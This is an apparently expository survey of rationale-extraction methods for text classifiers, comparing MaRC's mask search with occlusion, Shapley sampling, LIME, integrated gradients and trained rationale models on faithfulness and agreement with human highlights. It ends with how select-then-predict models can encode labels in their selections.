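The idea of searching for a mask comes from work on images. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the smallest region of a photograph that they had to blur before a classifier stopped recognising its content, a task they called the deletion game. The reverse task, the preservation game, is to find the smallest region that is enough for recognition. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred the spoon and the jar of sauce by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier, probably because the training photographs for that label contained more spoons than jars.

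They also found that such a search can produce misleading masks. For a photograph of a cup, one mask added fine swirls along the rim, and the classifier no longer recognised the cup although it was still plainly visible. In another photograph, the mask put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of hiding the pole that the label referred to. Masks like these work because networks behave oddly on unnatural images, and they reveal little about how the network classified the original.

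Fong and Vedaldi guarded against such tricks mainly by making the mask coarse. They optimised a grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it eightfold and blurred it. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values and randomly shifted the mask by a few pixels during the search, so that a solution couldn't depend on exact positions. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) describes a similar search, run separately for each image, that replaces parts of the network's internal representation with noise. This search also passes its mask values through a sigmoid, then smooths them with a Gaussian blur of fixed width.

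MaRC combines the deletion and preservation games in one objective. It also replaces the coarse grid and fixed blur with spreads that the search adjusts, so the mask can be smooth in some places and sharp in others.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) describe MaRC as extending input optimisation from images to text, but other researchers had already run similar searches on text classifiers. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, optimised a separate noise mask for each text inside BERT, in most experiments after the ninth of its twelve layers. By then, each position's representation contains information from other words, so masking it doesn't cleanly keep or remove a word. MaRC masks the words before the network processes them, which makes the result easier to interpret as a rationale. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution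 Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested a gradient search on text, modelled on Fong and Vedaldi's. MaRC's contribution to text is therefore the joint objective and the adjustable spreads.

MaRC also works on images, with one mask value per pixel and distances measured across the picture. An extra penalty discourages differences between adjacent pixels. No single colour is a safe replacement for masked pixels, because part of the picture may already have that colour, and a network may treat even a plain patch as informative. Brinner and Zarrieß averaged the objective over black, white and the dataset's mean colour for one network. For another, which seemed to associate plain colours with particular categories, they used a blurred copy of the picture. Their printed formula for images reverses the signs of the first two terms in the text version.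 This is presumably a misprint, since minimising it as printed would hide the evidence instead of keeping it.

### Running MaRC on BERT

BERT splits rare words into pieces, and all pieces of a word share one mask value. Every weight starts at 1.2 and every spread at 2, so words that aren't near the start or end of the text get a mask value of about 0.95. The search therefore begins with nearly the whole text and removes words.

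To prevent the kind of artefact that Fong and Vedaldi saw, the program adds a little random noise to both versions of the text at each step and sets 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random, so the mask has to work under many small disturbances. Brinner and Zarrieß also found it essential to use an optimiser with momentum, which keeps some of the direction of earlier steps and makes the search less likely to get stuck. BERT accepts at most 510 tokens of text at once, so they split longer reviews into overlapping segments, found a mask for each, and blended the masks where the segments overlapped.

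For each review, MaRC's search runs the classifier hundreds of times and calculates a gradient after each run, whereas a trained extractor needs one pass. On modern hardware, the search takes two to three minutes per review with the standard version of BERT, so explaining all 2,000 reviews one at a time would take about three to four days. MaRC is therefore too slow for many real-time uses, but speed matters much less when auditing a few dozen decisions.

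Two of their choices affect what the rationales mean. First, they had no suitable data for tuning on the overlap scores, so they picked the settings by judging how coherent the explanations looked on a separate set of reviews. This favours masks that look sensible to people, whether or not the masks are more faithful.

The second choice was to use the correct label in the search, as they do in their scores, even when the classifier had predicted the other one. The classifier was right on 96.5% of the test reviews, so this affects only about seven of the 200. Namazov and colleagues used the predicted label because a system in real use doesn't have the correct one. Their legal classifier had an F1 score of only 0.77, so the choice mattered more. They also report a noise level of 0.3, ten times the original 0.03, although they say they kept the original settings wherever possible. Either their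 searches were much noisier or one of the figures is a misprint.

### Searching over whole words

Hase and colleagues searched only over masks of zeros and ones, because a finished explanation has to keep or drop whole words. A text of n words has 2ⁿ such masks. A computer can check all 1,024 masks for a ten-word text, but longer texts have too many to check one by one. Their Parallel Local Search starts from ten random selections of a fixed size, tries small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves. It usually stops after 1,000 runs of the classifier in total. They also tested Anchors, an older method that looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction when the rest of the text varies.

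Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, search for the ranking of a sentence's words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their film-review data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they use a beam search that builds the ranking from the most important word down and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They ask why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality would use an explanation that wasn't designed to optimise them. One answer they consider is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

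The same concern applies to MaRC, because the first two terms of its objective are logarithmic versions of what the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure. It should therefore do well on both scores almost by design. The match isn't exact, because MaRC optimises a blended mask, while the scores test rationales made of whole words, at many lengths.

### Scoring words without a search

Most post-hoc methods don't search for a mask at all. They compute an importance score for each word directly.

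Occlusion removes one word or short span at a time and records how much the probability drops. It can miss repeated evidence. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any single adjective may not change the probability, so all three may get low scores. In MaRC, the complement's probability stays high until the mask has removed all three, so the search favors including them all.

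Shapley value sampling starts from an empty text and adds the words one at a time in a random order. It records how much each word changes the output and averages these changes over many orders. This captures some of the interaction between words but is slow, because each order requires one run of the classifier per word. Brinner and Zarrieß used 25 orders, or about 10,000 runs for a 400-word review.

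LIME masks random parts of the text many times and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model. Brinner and Zarrieß used only 50 masked versions of each text, whereas Fong and Vedaldi cite 5,000 for images. LIME may therefore be capable of better results than Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison shows.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each word's representation changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that this response can be zero even for a decisive word. If two strong words of praise already bring the output close to its maximum, making one of them slightly stronger makes no difference. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from an uninformative baseline to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. The words'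 scores then sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the baseline and the text. This takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, and Brinner and Zarrieß used 50.

These methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley method gives each input half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

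### Is a specialised model unnecessary?

Brinner and Zarrieß used an ordinary classifier, with no component for selecting words. MaRC still found rationales that agreed with human highlights better than those of the other post-hoc methods they tested. They argue that if rationale extraction means finding such passages, an ordinary classifier already contains the necessary information, and nobody has to train a separate model to extract it.

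This argument can show that something is possible, since one working example is enough, but it relies on a single dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß considered that dataset the only suitable one because most others don't have highlights of whole passages. The conclusion also relies on a narrow definition of the task, which leaves out the exclusion guarantee of select-then-predict models.

The procedure also relies on human judgement, which the phrase "without training a specialized model" doesn't suggest. The smoothness penalty is based on the assumption that rationales are continuous passages, and the researchers chose the settings by eye. To turn each mask into a definite rationale, they fitted a small statistical model that predicts what percentage of a review's words to keep. Its only input is the share of words with a mask value above 0.1, and they fitted it using the human highlights of the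 other test reviews. They did this for every method, so it doesn't favour MaRC over the post-hoc methods it was compared with, but it makes two of the three measures of agreement with people depend on human examples. The third measure and the faithfulness scores use only the ranking of the words.

A trained model may still be useful, even if it is unnecessary. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* describes Brinner and Zarrieß's later model as a neural-network version of MaRC. It is an amortised explainer, a network that learns from many texts to output the weights and spreads that MaRC would have to search for on each text. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that this should improve the masks as well as save time. A search on a single text can overfit, picking up quirks in the classifier's response to that text and including unexpected passages. These quirks differ between texts, so a network trained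 on many texts mostly learns the patterns that recur.

The same averaging could also hide a word that the classifier did rely on. If the classifier based its decision about one review on an odd word that rarely matters elsewhere, an extractor trained on thousands of reviews might learn to leave that word out, while a fresh search on that review would have a chance of finding it.

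## What do direct comparisons of the two show?

Brinner and Zarrieß first compared MaRC only with other post-hoc methods. In a later paper, they also compared it with trained rationale models and with a network trained to reproduce MaRC's masks. Comparing MaRC with this network is a fairer test of what training adds, because both explain the same classifier, while a rationale model comes with its own predictor.

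### MaRC against other post-hoc methods

For the first experiment, Brinner and Zarrieß split the 2,000 film reviews into ten parts. They trained BERT on eight, used the ninth to choose MaRC's settings, and tested on the remaining 200 reviews, in which annotators had marked all the evidence. Every method explained this same classifier and was given the correct label. The table compares MaRC with four of the other methods.

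| Method | Token F1 | Ranking precision | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

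The first three columns measure agreement with the annotators. Token F1 measures the overlap between the words the annotators highlighted and the words a method selects. Ranking precision (mean average precision) is higher when a method ranks the highlighted words nearer the top. Span F1 counts a highlighted passage as found only if a selected passage shares with it more than half of the words in either passage.

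MaRC agreed best with the annotators on all three measures, but no method clearly beat the token F1 that would come from selecting the entire review as the rationale. The annotators marked 31.4% of the words, so selecting everything would give a precision of about 0.314, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 2 · 0.314 / 1.314, or about 0.48. Ranking precision is more informative, because a random order would score only about 0.32. MaRC's lead is clearest on span F1, but with a score of 0.163 it still missed most of the passages.

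MaRC did well on faithfulness, but Shapley value sampling beat it on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Occlusion had slightly better sufficiency than MaRC, and integrated gradients had slightly better comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute Shapley's success to its procedure, which adds words and records how the output changes, much as the two scores do. But MaRC's objective also resembles the scores, so this similarity probably doesn't fully explain Shapley's success.

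Even when MaRC finds a good rationale, it may lose points partly because of how it orders the words outside it. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label an average probability of 0.96 on the full reviews. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, blanking every word would lower that average to 0.5, a drop of 0.46, because the classifier's two probabilities for a blank page must add up to 1. Shapley sampling's average drop of 0.728 is much larger, which means that the leftover words usually led the classifier to the opposite label. Shapley sampling gives negative scores to words that lower the label's probability, so those words rank last and stay in the text longest. MaRC's mask values can't go below 0, so a word about the plot and a word against the label may both get a value close to 0, and their order then depends on tiny differences.

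Brinner and Zarrieß also removed parts of MaRC's objective one at a time. Without the sparsity penalty, sufficiency worsened from 0.028 to 0.120 and comprehensiveness fell to 0.266. Without the random noise, sufficiency was 0.034 and comprehensiveness 0.487. Without the smoothness penalty, which favors continuous passages, sufficiency worsened to 0.036 but comprehensiveness rose to 0.535. By these measures, the smoothness penalty makes little difference to faithfulness.

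The results on images were similar. Brinner and Zarrieß tested two networks on 500 photographs from ImageNet and averaged the scores over four ways of blanking out pixels. MaRC had the best sufficiency on both networks, 0.196 and 0.139. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.641 on both networks compared with MaRC's 0.612 and 0.596. MaRC did better than Fong and Vedaldi's original mask search on both measures and both networks, though only narrowly on comprehensiveness. On one network, comprehensiveness barely separated the nine methods, which all scored between 0.586 and 0.641.

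### An independent test

Only one other study here, by Namazov and colleagues, tested MaRC. On their European Court of Human Rights cases, unlike on the film reviews, MaRC came first on both faithfulness scores. Its rescaled sufficiency was 0.61, while the other methods scored close to the 0.25 of a random ranking. Its comprehensiveness was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the runner-up, ISR, and 0.45 for a random ranking. ISR tries several post-hoc methods on each text and keeps the selection that changes the classifier's output most.

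But each method set its own rationale length, and a longer rationale can improve both scores. In the ten cases that the legal expert read, MaRC's rationales came to 5,183 tokens and a human lawyer's came to 3,959. Namazov and colleagues therefore ran another test, removing equal shares of top-ranked words and retraining the classifier. Ranking words by the classifier's attention weights did best in this test, and ISR did better than MaRC.

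They also measured the classifier's F1 score when it received only the rationales. It was 0.73 on the words with the most attention, 0.58 on MaRC's rationales and 0.51 on random ones, compared with 0.77 on full texts. These scores are hard to reconcile with MaRC's excellent sufficiency. The attention-based rationales may have usually kept the predicted label but lowered the classifier's confidence in it, while MaRC's rationales kept the confidence high in many cases and changed the label in others. Whatever the reason, whether MaRC ranks first depends on the measure of faithfulness.

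None of these experiments included a trained extractor. Brinner and Zarrieß left them out because such models don't explain existing classifiers and usually output yes-or-no masks, which don't rank the words. The lack of a ranking is only a practical obstacle. Lei and colleagues' extractor, for example, computes a probability for each word before it draws the mask, and the words can be ranked by those probabilities. Token F1 and span F1 don't need a ranking.

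The first MaRC experiment therefore supports the extraction claim, at least relative to other post-hoc methods. It also partly supports the claim that MaRC's rationales are faithful, since keeping or removing the top-ranked words affected the classifier roughly as it should. It doesn't test whether MaRC matches trained extractors.

### Adding trained rationale models

Brinner and Zarrieß made that comparison themselves in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. The paper's main purpose is to present their own trained model, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). A single network classifies the text and produces the masks:

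1. The network reads the full text. It outputs a probability for each category and, for each word and category, a weight and a spread, which MaRC's formula turns into a mask.
2. The training program uses the correct category's mask to make a kept text and a complement, and runs both through the same network.
3. It then adjusts the network so that its masks produce kept texts that get the correct label and complements that don't.

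The program trains the classifier only on full, unaltered texts, not masked ones, so the classifier should lose no accuracy. Its F1 score on the film reviews was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the difference to chance variation between training runs.

RTP has a trained extractor, but it predicts from the full text rather than only from the words it selects. Text outside the rationale can therefore affect the prediction, so RTP's masks need testing just as MaRC's do. RTP also doesn't explain an existing classifier, because one network produces both the masks and the predictions, and training the masks changes weights that the classifier uses.

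Brinner and Zarrieß's second dataset, INAS, contains 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. The task is to decide which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. One of them, the enemy release hypothesis, is that introduced species thrive because they have left their natural enemies behind. An abstract can address several hypotheses, so it may need a separate rationale for each. The task is also harder, and an ordinary classifier reached an F1 score of only 0.776.

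They compared RTP with post-hoc methods and with select-then-predict models. They wrote their own BERT versions of Lei and colleagues' pair of networks (the two-player model) and of Yu and colleagues' version with a complement predictor (the three-player model). They used an existing BERT version of A2R, the remedy for interlocking. L2E-MaRC is the network that imitates MaRC. "Suff." and "Comp." stand for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

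| Method | Film F1 | Film suff. | Film comp. | INAS F1 | INAS suff. | INAS comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.227 | 0.238 | – | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.776 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| Occlusion | 0.965 | −0.021 | 0.569 | 0.776 | 0.078 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.049 | 0.484 | 0.776 | 0.030 | 0.538 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.005 | 0.603 | 0.776 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
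| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| L2E-MaRC | 0.965 | −0.016 | 0.652 | 0.776 | 0.044 | 0.503 |
| Two-player model | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Three-player model | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.109 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| RTP | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

On the film reviews, all three select-then-predict models had lower comprehensiveness than every post-hoc method. The two-player model scored 0.210, lower even than the random ranking at 0.238. But the two-player and three-player models had better sufficiency than MaRC on both datasets, and the two-player model had the best sufficiency of all on INAS.

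Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that post-hoc methods give more faithful explanations than trained rationale models other than RTP. The comprehensiveness scores on the film data support this, but the INAS results are more mixed, with the three-player model scoring higher on comprehensiveness (0.472) than MaRC, occlusion and LIME.

RTP had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, but Shapley sampling came close on the film reviews and had the same sufficiency. On INAS, RTP's sufficiency of 0.088 was worse than MaRC's 0.040 and much worse than Shapley's −0.012. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that the best way to get good sufficiency is to score a few informative words highly across the text, which RTP's smoothness penalty discourages.

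MaRC looks weaker in the later experiment than in the first paper. In 2023 it had higher comprehensiveness than occlusion and LIME on the film reviews, but in the later experiment it had the lowest of all the post-hoc methods, including those two. Shapley sampling also ranked the human-highlighted words slightly better than MaRC (0.442 against 0.428), although MaRC kept its lead on matching whole passages.

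Shapley's comprehensiveness rose from 0.728 to 0.827, most likely because Brinner and Zarrieß trained a new classifier. They had also updated one of MaRC's penalties in the meantime, but that can't explain the rise. They used 25 random orders both times, and the classifier's accuracy was about the same. If the new classifier is the cause, retraining alone can change a comprehensiveness score by about 0.1, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

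### Why scores from different predictors are hard to compare

The five post-hoc methods and L2E-MaRC all explain the same classifier, so their scores differ only because their rankings differ. Each of the other models has its own predictor, so its scores also depend on how missing words affect that predictor.

The problem is clear in the two-player model, whose predictor trains on short selections and so learns to find the label in very little text. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 on the full *Life* review, 0.97 on the rationale alone and 0.80 on everything else. Its sufficiency is then −0.01, which is excellent, and its comprehensiveness is 0.16, which is poor. The low comprehensiveness shows that the predictor can find evidence in the rest of the review when given that text. But it doesn't use that evidence when the model is in use, because it then receives only the rationale.

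An ordinary classifier trained only on full reviews may change its predictions much more than a rationale model does when words are removed. The same ranking could then get a comprehensiveness of 0.2 on one network and 0.5 on the other. Crothers and colleagues found such differences between BERT and RoBERTa, and the differences should be at least as large between networks trained on different kinds of input.

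Chan and colleagues went further and trained classifiers to do well on the scores. Their framework, UNIREX, trains a classifier and an extractor together and adds penalties for poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The penalty for comprehensiveness is

penalty = max(−m, loss on the full text − loss without the rationale) + m

where m is how much the classifier's loss must rise when the rationale is removed. With m = 0.5 and a loss of 0.1 on the full text, a loss of 0.3 without the rationale gives a penalty of 0.3. If the loss without the rationale rises to 0.6 or more, the penalty disappears.

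This penalty mainly changes the classifier. Gradients can't pass through the step that keeps the top k per cent of words, because each word is either kept or dropped, so training can't use the penalty to correct the extractor's choices. The penalty instead makes the classifier depend more on the words the extractor picks, while the extractor learns from human highlights. In one version, the classifier and extractor are separate networks. In another, they share a text encoder, which turns words into internal representations, so the penalty also affects the extractor.

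The next table gives results on short film-review snippets. Chan and colleagues averaged the scores over rationale lengths from 1% to 50%. Integrated gradients approximates its scores in steps, and more steps give a better approximation.

| Source of the word scores | Classifier | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | Ordinary | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.265 |
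| Random numbers | Trained with the penalties | 0.327 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | Trained with the penalties | 0.171 | 0.292 |
| Separate extractor | Trained with the penalties | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Extractor with shared encoder | Trained with the penalties | 0.113 | 0.302 |

Training the classifier with the penalties raised the comprehensiveness of three-step integrated gradients from 0.119 to 0.292 and improved its sufficiency, although the method for scoring the words was the same. Even random word scores, which can't explain a prediction, got a comprehensiveness of 0.171 on a classifier trained with the penalties, higher than integrated gradients got on the ordinary one. Their sufficiency was worse, so a reader who checked both measures would have noticed a problem. The classifiers in the table all had an accuracy of 93% to 94%, so accuracy doesn't show how differently they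 react to missing words.

The scores also depend on which penalty is used in training. When Chan and colleagues trained the shared-encoder version with only the comprehensiveness penalty, comprehensiveness rose to 0.350 but sufficiency worsened to 0.310, almost as bad as for random numbers. With only the sufficiency penalty, comprehensiveness dropped to 0.166. A trained model may therefore score well on a measure because its developers trained it to do so.

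This isn't necessarily a weakness of UNIREX. If someone is free to choose a new classifier, one that depends on a small set of visible words may be easier to understand, and here it was about as accurate. But the scores describe the classifier and extractor together, so they don't show that the extractor would explain an ordinary classifier better than a post-hoc method would.

The comparison also depends on how much computing time the post-hoc method gets. Chan and colleagues limited integrated gradients to three steps in their main experiments to keep its computation similar to that of the other methods. The separate extractor beats the three-step version by 0.200 in comprehensiveness, but its lead over the 50-step version is 0.054, which is less than the extractor's own variation between training runs (± 0.090). The extractor is still much faster, taking less than a thousandth of a second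 per text, whereas 50 steps of integrated gradients took about a tenth of a second.

The three-step limit may also explain why the two papers' results differ on select-then-predict models. On average over Chan and colleagues' five datasets, FRESH and A2R had higher faithfulness scores but lower accuracy than integrated gradients. In Brinner and Zarrieß's experiments, A2R did worse than integrated gradients on both scores and both datasets. Brinner and Zarrieß gave integrated gradients 50 steps, which made it a much stronger baseline.

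Chan and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rationales to predict a model's output. Five annotators looked at 50 snippets with highlighted words and guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX's separate extractor, but only 41.2% of the time, worse than chance, with a version of A2R that had also learned from human highlights. This A2R model's rationales matched the human highlights well, but its predictor often gave the wrong label. When it did, the human-like rationales misled annotators about the model's prediction by pointing to the correct label.

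### A trained explainer for the same classifier

L2E-MaRC avoids the problem of different predictors. L2E ("learning to explain") is an existing method for training a network to reproduce the output of a slower explainer. Brinner and Zarrieß ran MaRC on the training texts, grouped the mask values by size into five bins, and trained a network to predict each word's bin. For each word in a new text, the network outputs a probability for each bin. The word's score is the average of the bins' mean values, weighted by these probabilities.

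The classifier is the same one that MaRC explains, and the network never learns from anything but MaRC's masks. One might expect it to be a slightly worse copy of MaRC. Instead, it did better on most measures:

| Measure | MaRC, film | L2E-MaRC, film | MaRC, INAS | L2E-MaRC, INAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.036 | −0.016 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.478 | 0.652 | 0.459 | 0.503 |
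| Ranking of highlighted words | 0.428 | 0.565 | 0.366 | 0.431 |
| Match with whole passages | 0.181 | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0.174 |

On the film reviews, comprehensiveness rose by 0.174 and sufficiency also improved. On INAS, comprehensiveness rose by only 0.044 and sufficiency was very slightly worse. Brinner and Zarrieß report no margins of error, so the INAS differences may be due to chance. The film result is less likely to be due to chance, and it is evidence against the view that a fresh search for each text must produce more faithful rationales than a trained explainer.

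Brinner and Zarrieß again argue that training on many texts reduces overfitting to any one of them. They offer this as the reason L2E-MaRC and RTP agree better with human highlights. They don't apply it specifically to comprehensiveness, but it could explain part of that gain too. If MaRC includes a passage only because of an odd reaction to half-blended words, removing the passage completely may have little effect, and a network that leaves it out would score better.

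One of at least two other possible explanations is that L2E-MaRC picked the telling words and skipped their neighbours. It scores each word without a smoothness penalty, so its top-ranked words may be more scattered, and it matched whole passages less well than MaRC on both datasets. But the lack of a penalty probably can't by itself explain a gain of 0.174, since removing the penalty from MaRC in the first experiment raised comprehensiveness by only 0.017.

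The other possibility is that L2E-MaRC is better at ordering words. MaRC looks for one good division between kept and removed words, and many of its values may be close to 0 or 1, but the scores are averaged over 19 cut-offs. A network that has seen many masks can learn that "dreadful" is nearly always in the lowest bin for positive reviews, while the name of a town is sometimes in a higher one because it was near praise. It would then rank "dreadful" below the town's name, whereas MaRC's mask for a single review might barely distinguish them. That would raise the averaged comprehensiveness without making the rationale at any particular length much better. Comparing the two methods at a single length would help show which explanation is right, but Brinner and Zarrieß report only the averages.

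Shapley value sampling, the best untrained method in the comparison, explained the same classifiers as L2E-MaRC and beat it on both scores and both datasets. Its comprehensiveness was 0.827 on the film reviews, against L2E-MaRC's 0.652, and 0.587 on INAS, against 0.503. L2E-MaRC's success therefore doesn't show that faithful rationales require a trained explainer. If these scores are a fair test, Shapley value sampling gives more faithful rationales than both MaRC and the explainer trained to imitate MaRC.

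The trained methods also had some help from human highlights. After each round of training, Brinner and Zarrieß tested each model on a separate validation set, and they kept the version that did best on classification and agreement with human highlights together. The models weren't trained on the highlights, but selecting them this way gives them an advantage over MaRC on the plausibility measures, because MaRC's search on the test reviews doesn't use highlights.

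### When trained explainers make mistakes

An explainer can do well on average and still explain some texts badly. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) studied this problem in *Selective Explanations* for amortised explainers that approximate Shapley values. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every possible subset of the words, so they used values computed from a very large number of runs as their standard. They trained their explainers for text on much rougher estimates, each computed from 12 random orders of the words.

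One example is a restaurant review that calls the pizza better than most chain pizza, then calls the cheese "not amazing" and the crust bland. The classifier predicted "negative". The accurate Shapley values identified "not amazing" as a reason, but the amortised explainer missed it and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Averaging over many texts can be expected to cause such errors.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed two ways of predicting such errors. One is to train 20 explainers that differ only in their random starting points and check where they disagree. The other is to train an additional network to estimate the explainer's error on each text. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the average squared error was 0.11 for all texts and below 0.07 for the half with the lowest predicted errors. On Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, it fell from 0.032 to below 0.007. For the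 text classifiers, the estimated errors identified bad explanations almost as well as the true errors would have.

For the unreliable texts, they run a short Shapley calculation and combine it with the amortised explanation:

combined score = λ · amortised score + (1 − λ) · sampled score

Suppose the amortised explainer gives a word a score of 0.1, the short calculation gives it 0.5, and a more careful calculation gives it 0.4. The best λ is then (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25, since 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.4. The careful calculation is too slow to run on every new text, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues choose one λ in advance for each group of texts with similar estimated errors.

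The results help explain how L2E-MaRC could improve on its teacher. On Toxigen, the amortised explainer was closer to the accurate Shapley values than the 12-order estimates were, even though it was trained on estimates of that kind. The random errors in thousands of rough explanations presumably averaged out. On Yelp, the 12-order estimates were more accurate. Whether a trained explainer beats a per-input calculation therefore depends on how noisy the calculation is and how well the patterns in the training texts apply to new ones. Combining the two methods reduced the error on both datasets.

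Monteiro Paes and colleagues also removed the top-ranked words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell, because closeness to Shapley values is not the same as faithfulness. Removing the amortised explainer's top words lowered accuracy less than removing those ranked highest by accurate Shapley values, which suggests that the explainer had missed some of the words that mattered most. On Yelp, correcting the explanations for the 60% of reviews with the highest estimated errors nearly closed this gap when the top 30% of words were removed.

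## Can a trained extractor hide the real reason for a prediction?

The trained explainers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested sometimes highlighted the wrong words by accident. Select-then-predict models have a more serious weakness. The predictor learns from the extractor's selections, so the two networks can develop a code in which the extractor predicts the label itself and signals it through the words it selects. The final prediction may then be right even though the rationale doesn't explain it.

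### A label in the number of words

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, constructed a simple case:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole review and predicts "positive" or "negative".
2. The extractor passes on the first word of the review if that prediction is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
3. The predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's answer from the words it receives.

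A trained extractor can hide the real reason for a prediction by classifying the review itself and encoding the label in the number of words it selects. For example, if a review opens with "Eddie Murphy", the extractor could select "Eddie" for a positive prediction and "Eddie Murphy" for a negative one. The predictor then only has to count the words, so the model can be as accurate as the classifier hidden in the extractor.

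Both premises of the argument for faithfulness by construction hold here, and so does its conclusion that no other word can affect the prediction once the selection is fixed. But the reason for the prediction is whatever the hidden classifier used, which could be anything in the review, not just the selected words.

A reader would notice that "Eddie Murphy" is a strange reason for a negative label. Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is harder to spot, in which the extractor passes on the three most positive words after a positive prediction and the three most negative words after a negative one. They also suggest training a single network to imitate both the classifier and the extractor. The resulting model has an extractor and a predictor, like any other rationale model, and gives sensible-looking rationales, but the extractor still determines the label before the predictor receives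 any input.

The complement predictor, Yu and colleagues' third network, doesn't prevent this. The extractor can select all the real evidence, leaving nothing useful among the dropped words, and add the one- or two-word signal. The predictor can then rely on the signal and ignore the evidence.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

These constructions show that the design allows such codes, but not that trained models use them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of them in real models. They call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The code could be the position of the selected words, or an arbitrary pairing such as commas for one category and full stops for another. The absence of evidence could also be a code, if the predictor learns to output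 one category whenever it finds no sign of the others.

To test for codes in the mask, they trained another network to guess each model's prediction from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. A dash means they couldn't get the training to work.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
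| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDb film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The masks clearly contain information about the predictions, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors use it. A mask can also reveal the label without the extractor having learned to encode it, for instance if the verdict tends to come at the end of negative reviews. FRESH gives a rough idea of how large this effect is, because its extractor gets no feedback from the predictor and so its training doesn't reward encoding the label. On the IMDb reviews, the gap between 54.2% and 69.1% suggests that joint training puts extra information in the mask. On the electronics reviews, the gap is small, and on a dataset about clinical trials, FRESH's masks revealed more than those of Lei and colleagues' model (38.9% against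 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%).

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a dominant selector, which extracts real evidence for its decision but makes that decision for a different reason. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate human highlights, which are unlikely to include a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. It therefore decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but gives "disappointed" as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but nobody could tell that from the rationale.

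The predictor learns to rely on the word "disappointed" because it is more informative when this extractor selects it. Suppose 70% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since some contain "not disappointed". If the extractor passes the word on only after classifying the review as negative, then perhaps 95% of the reviews in which the predictor receives it are negative.

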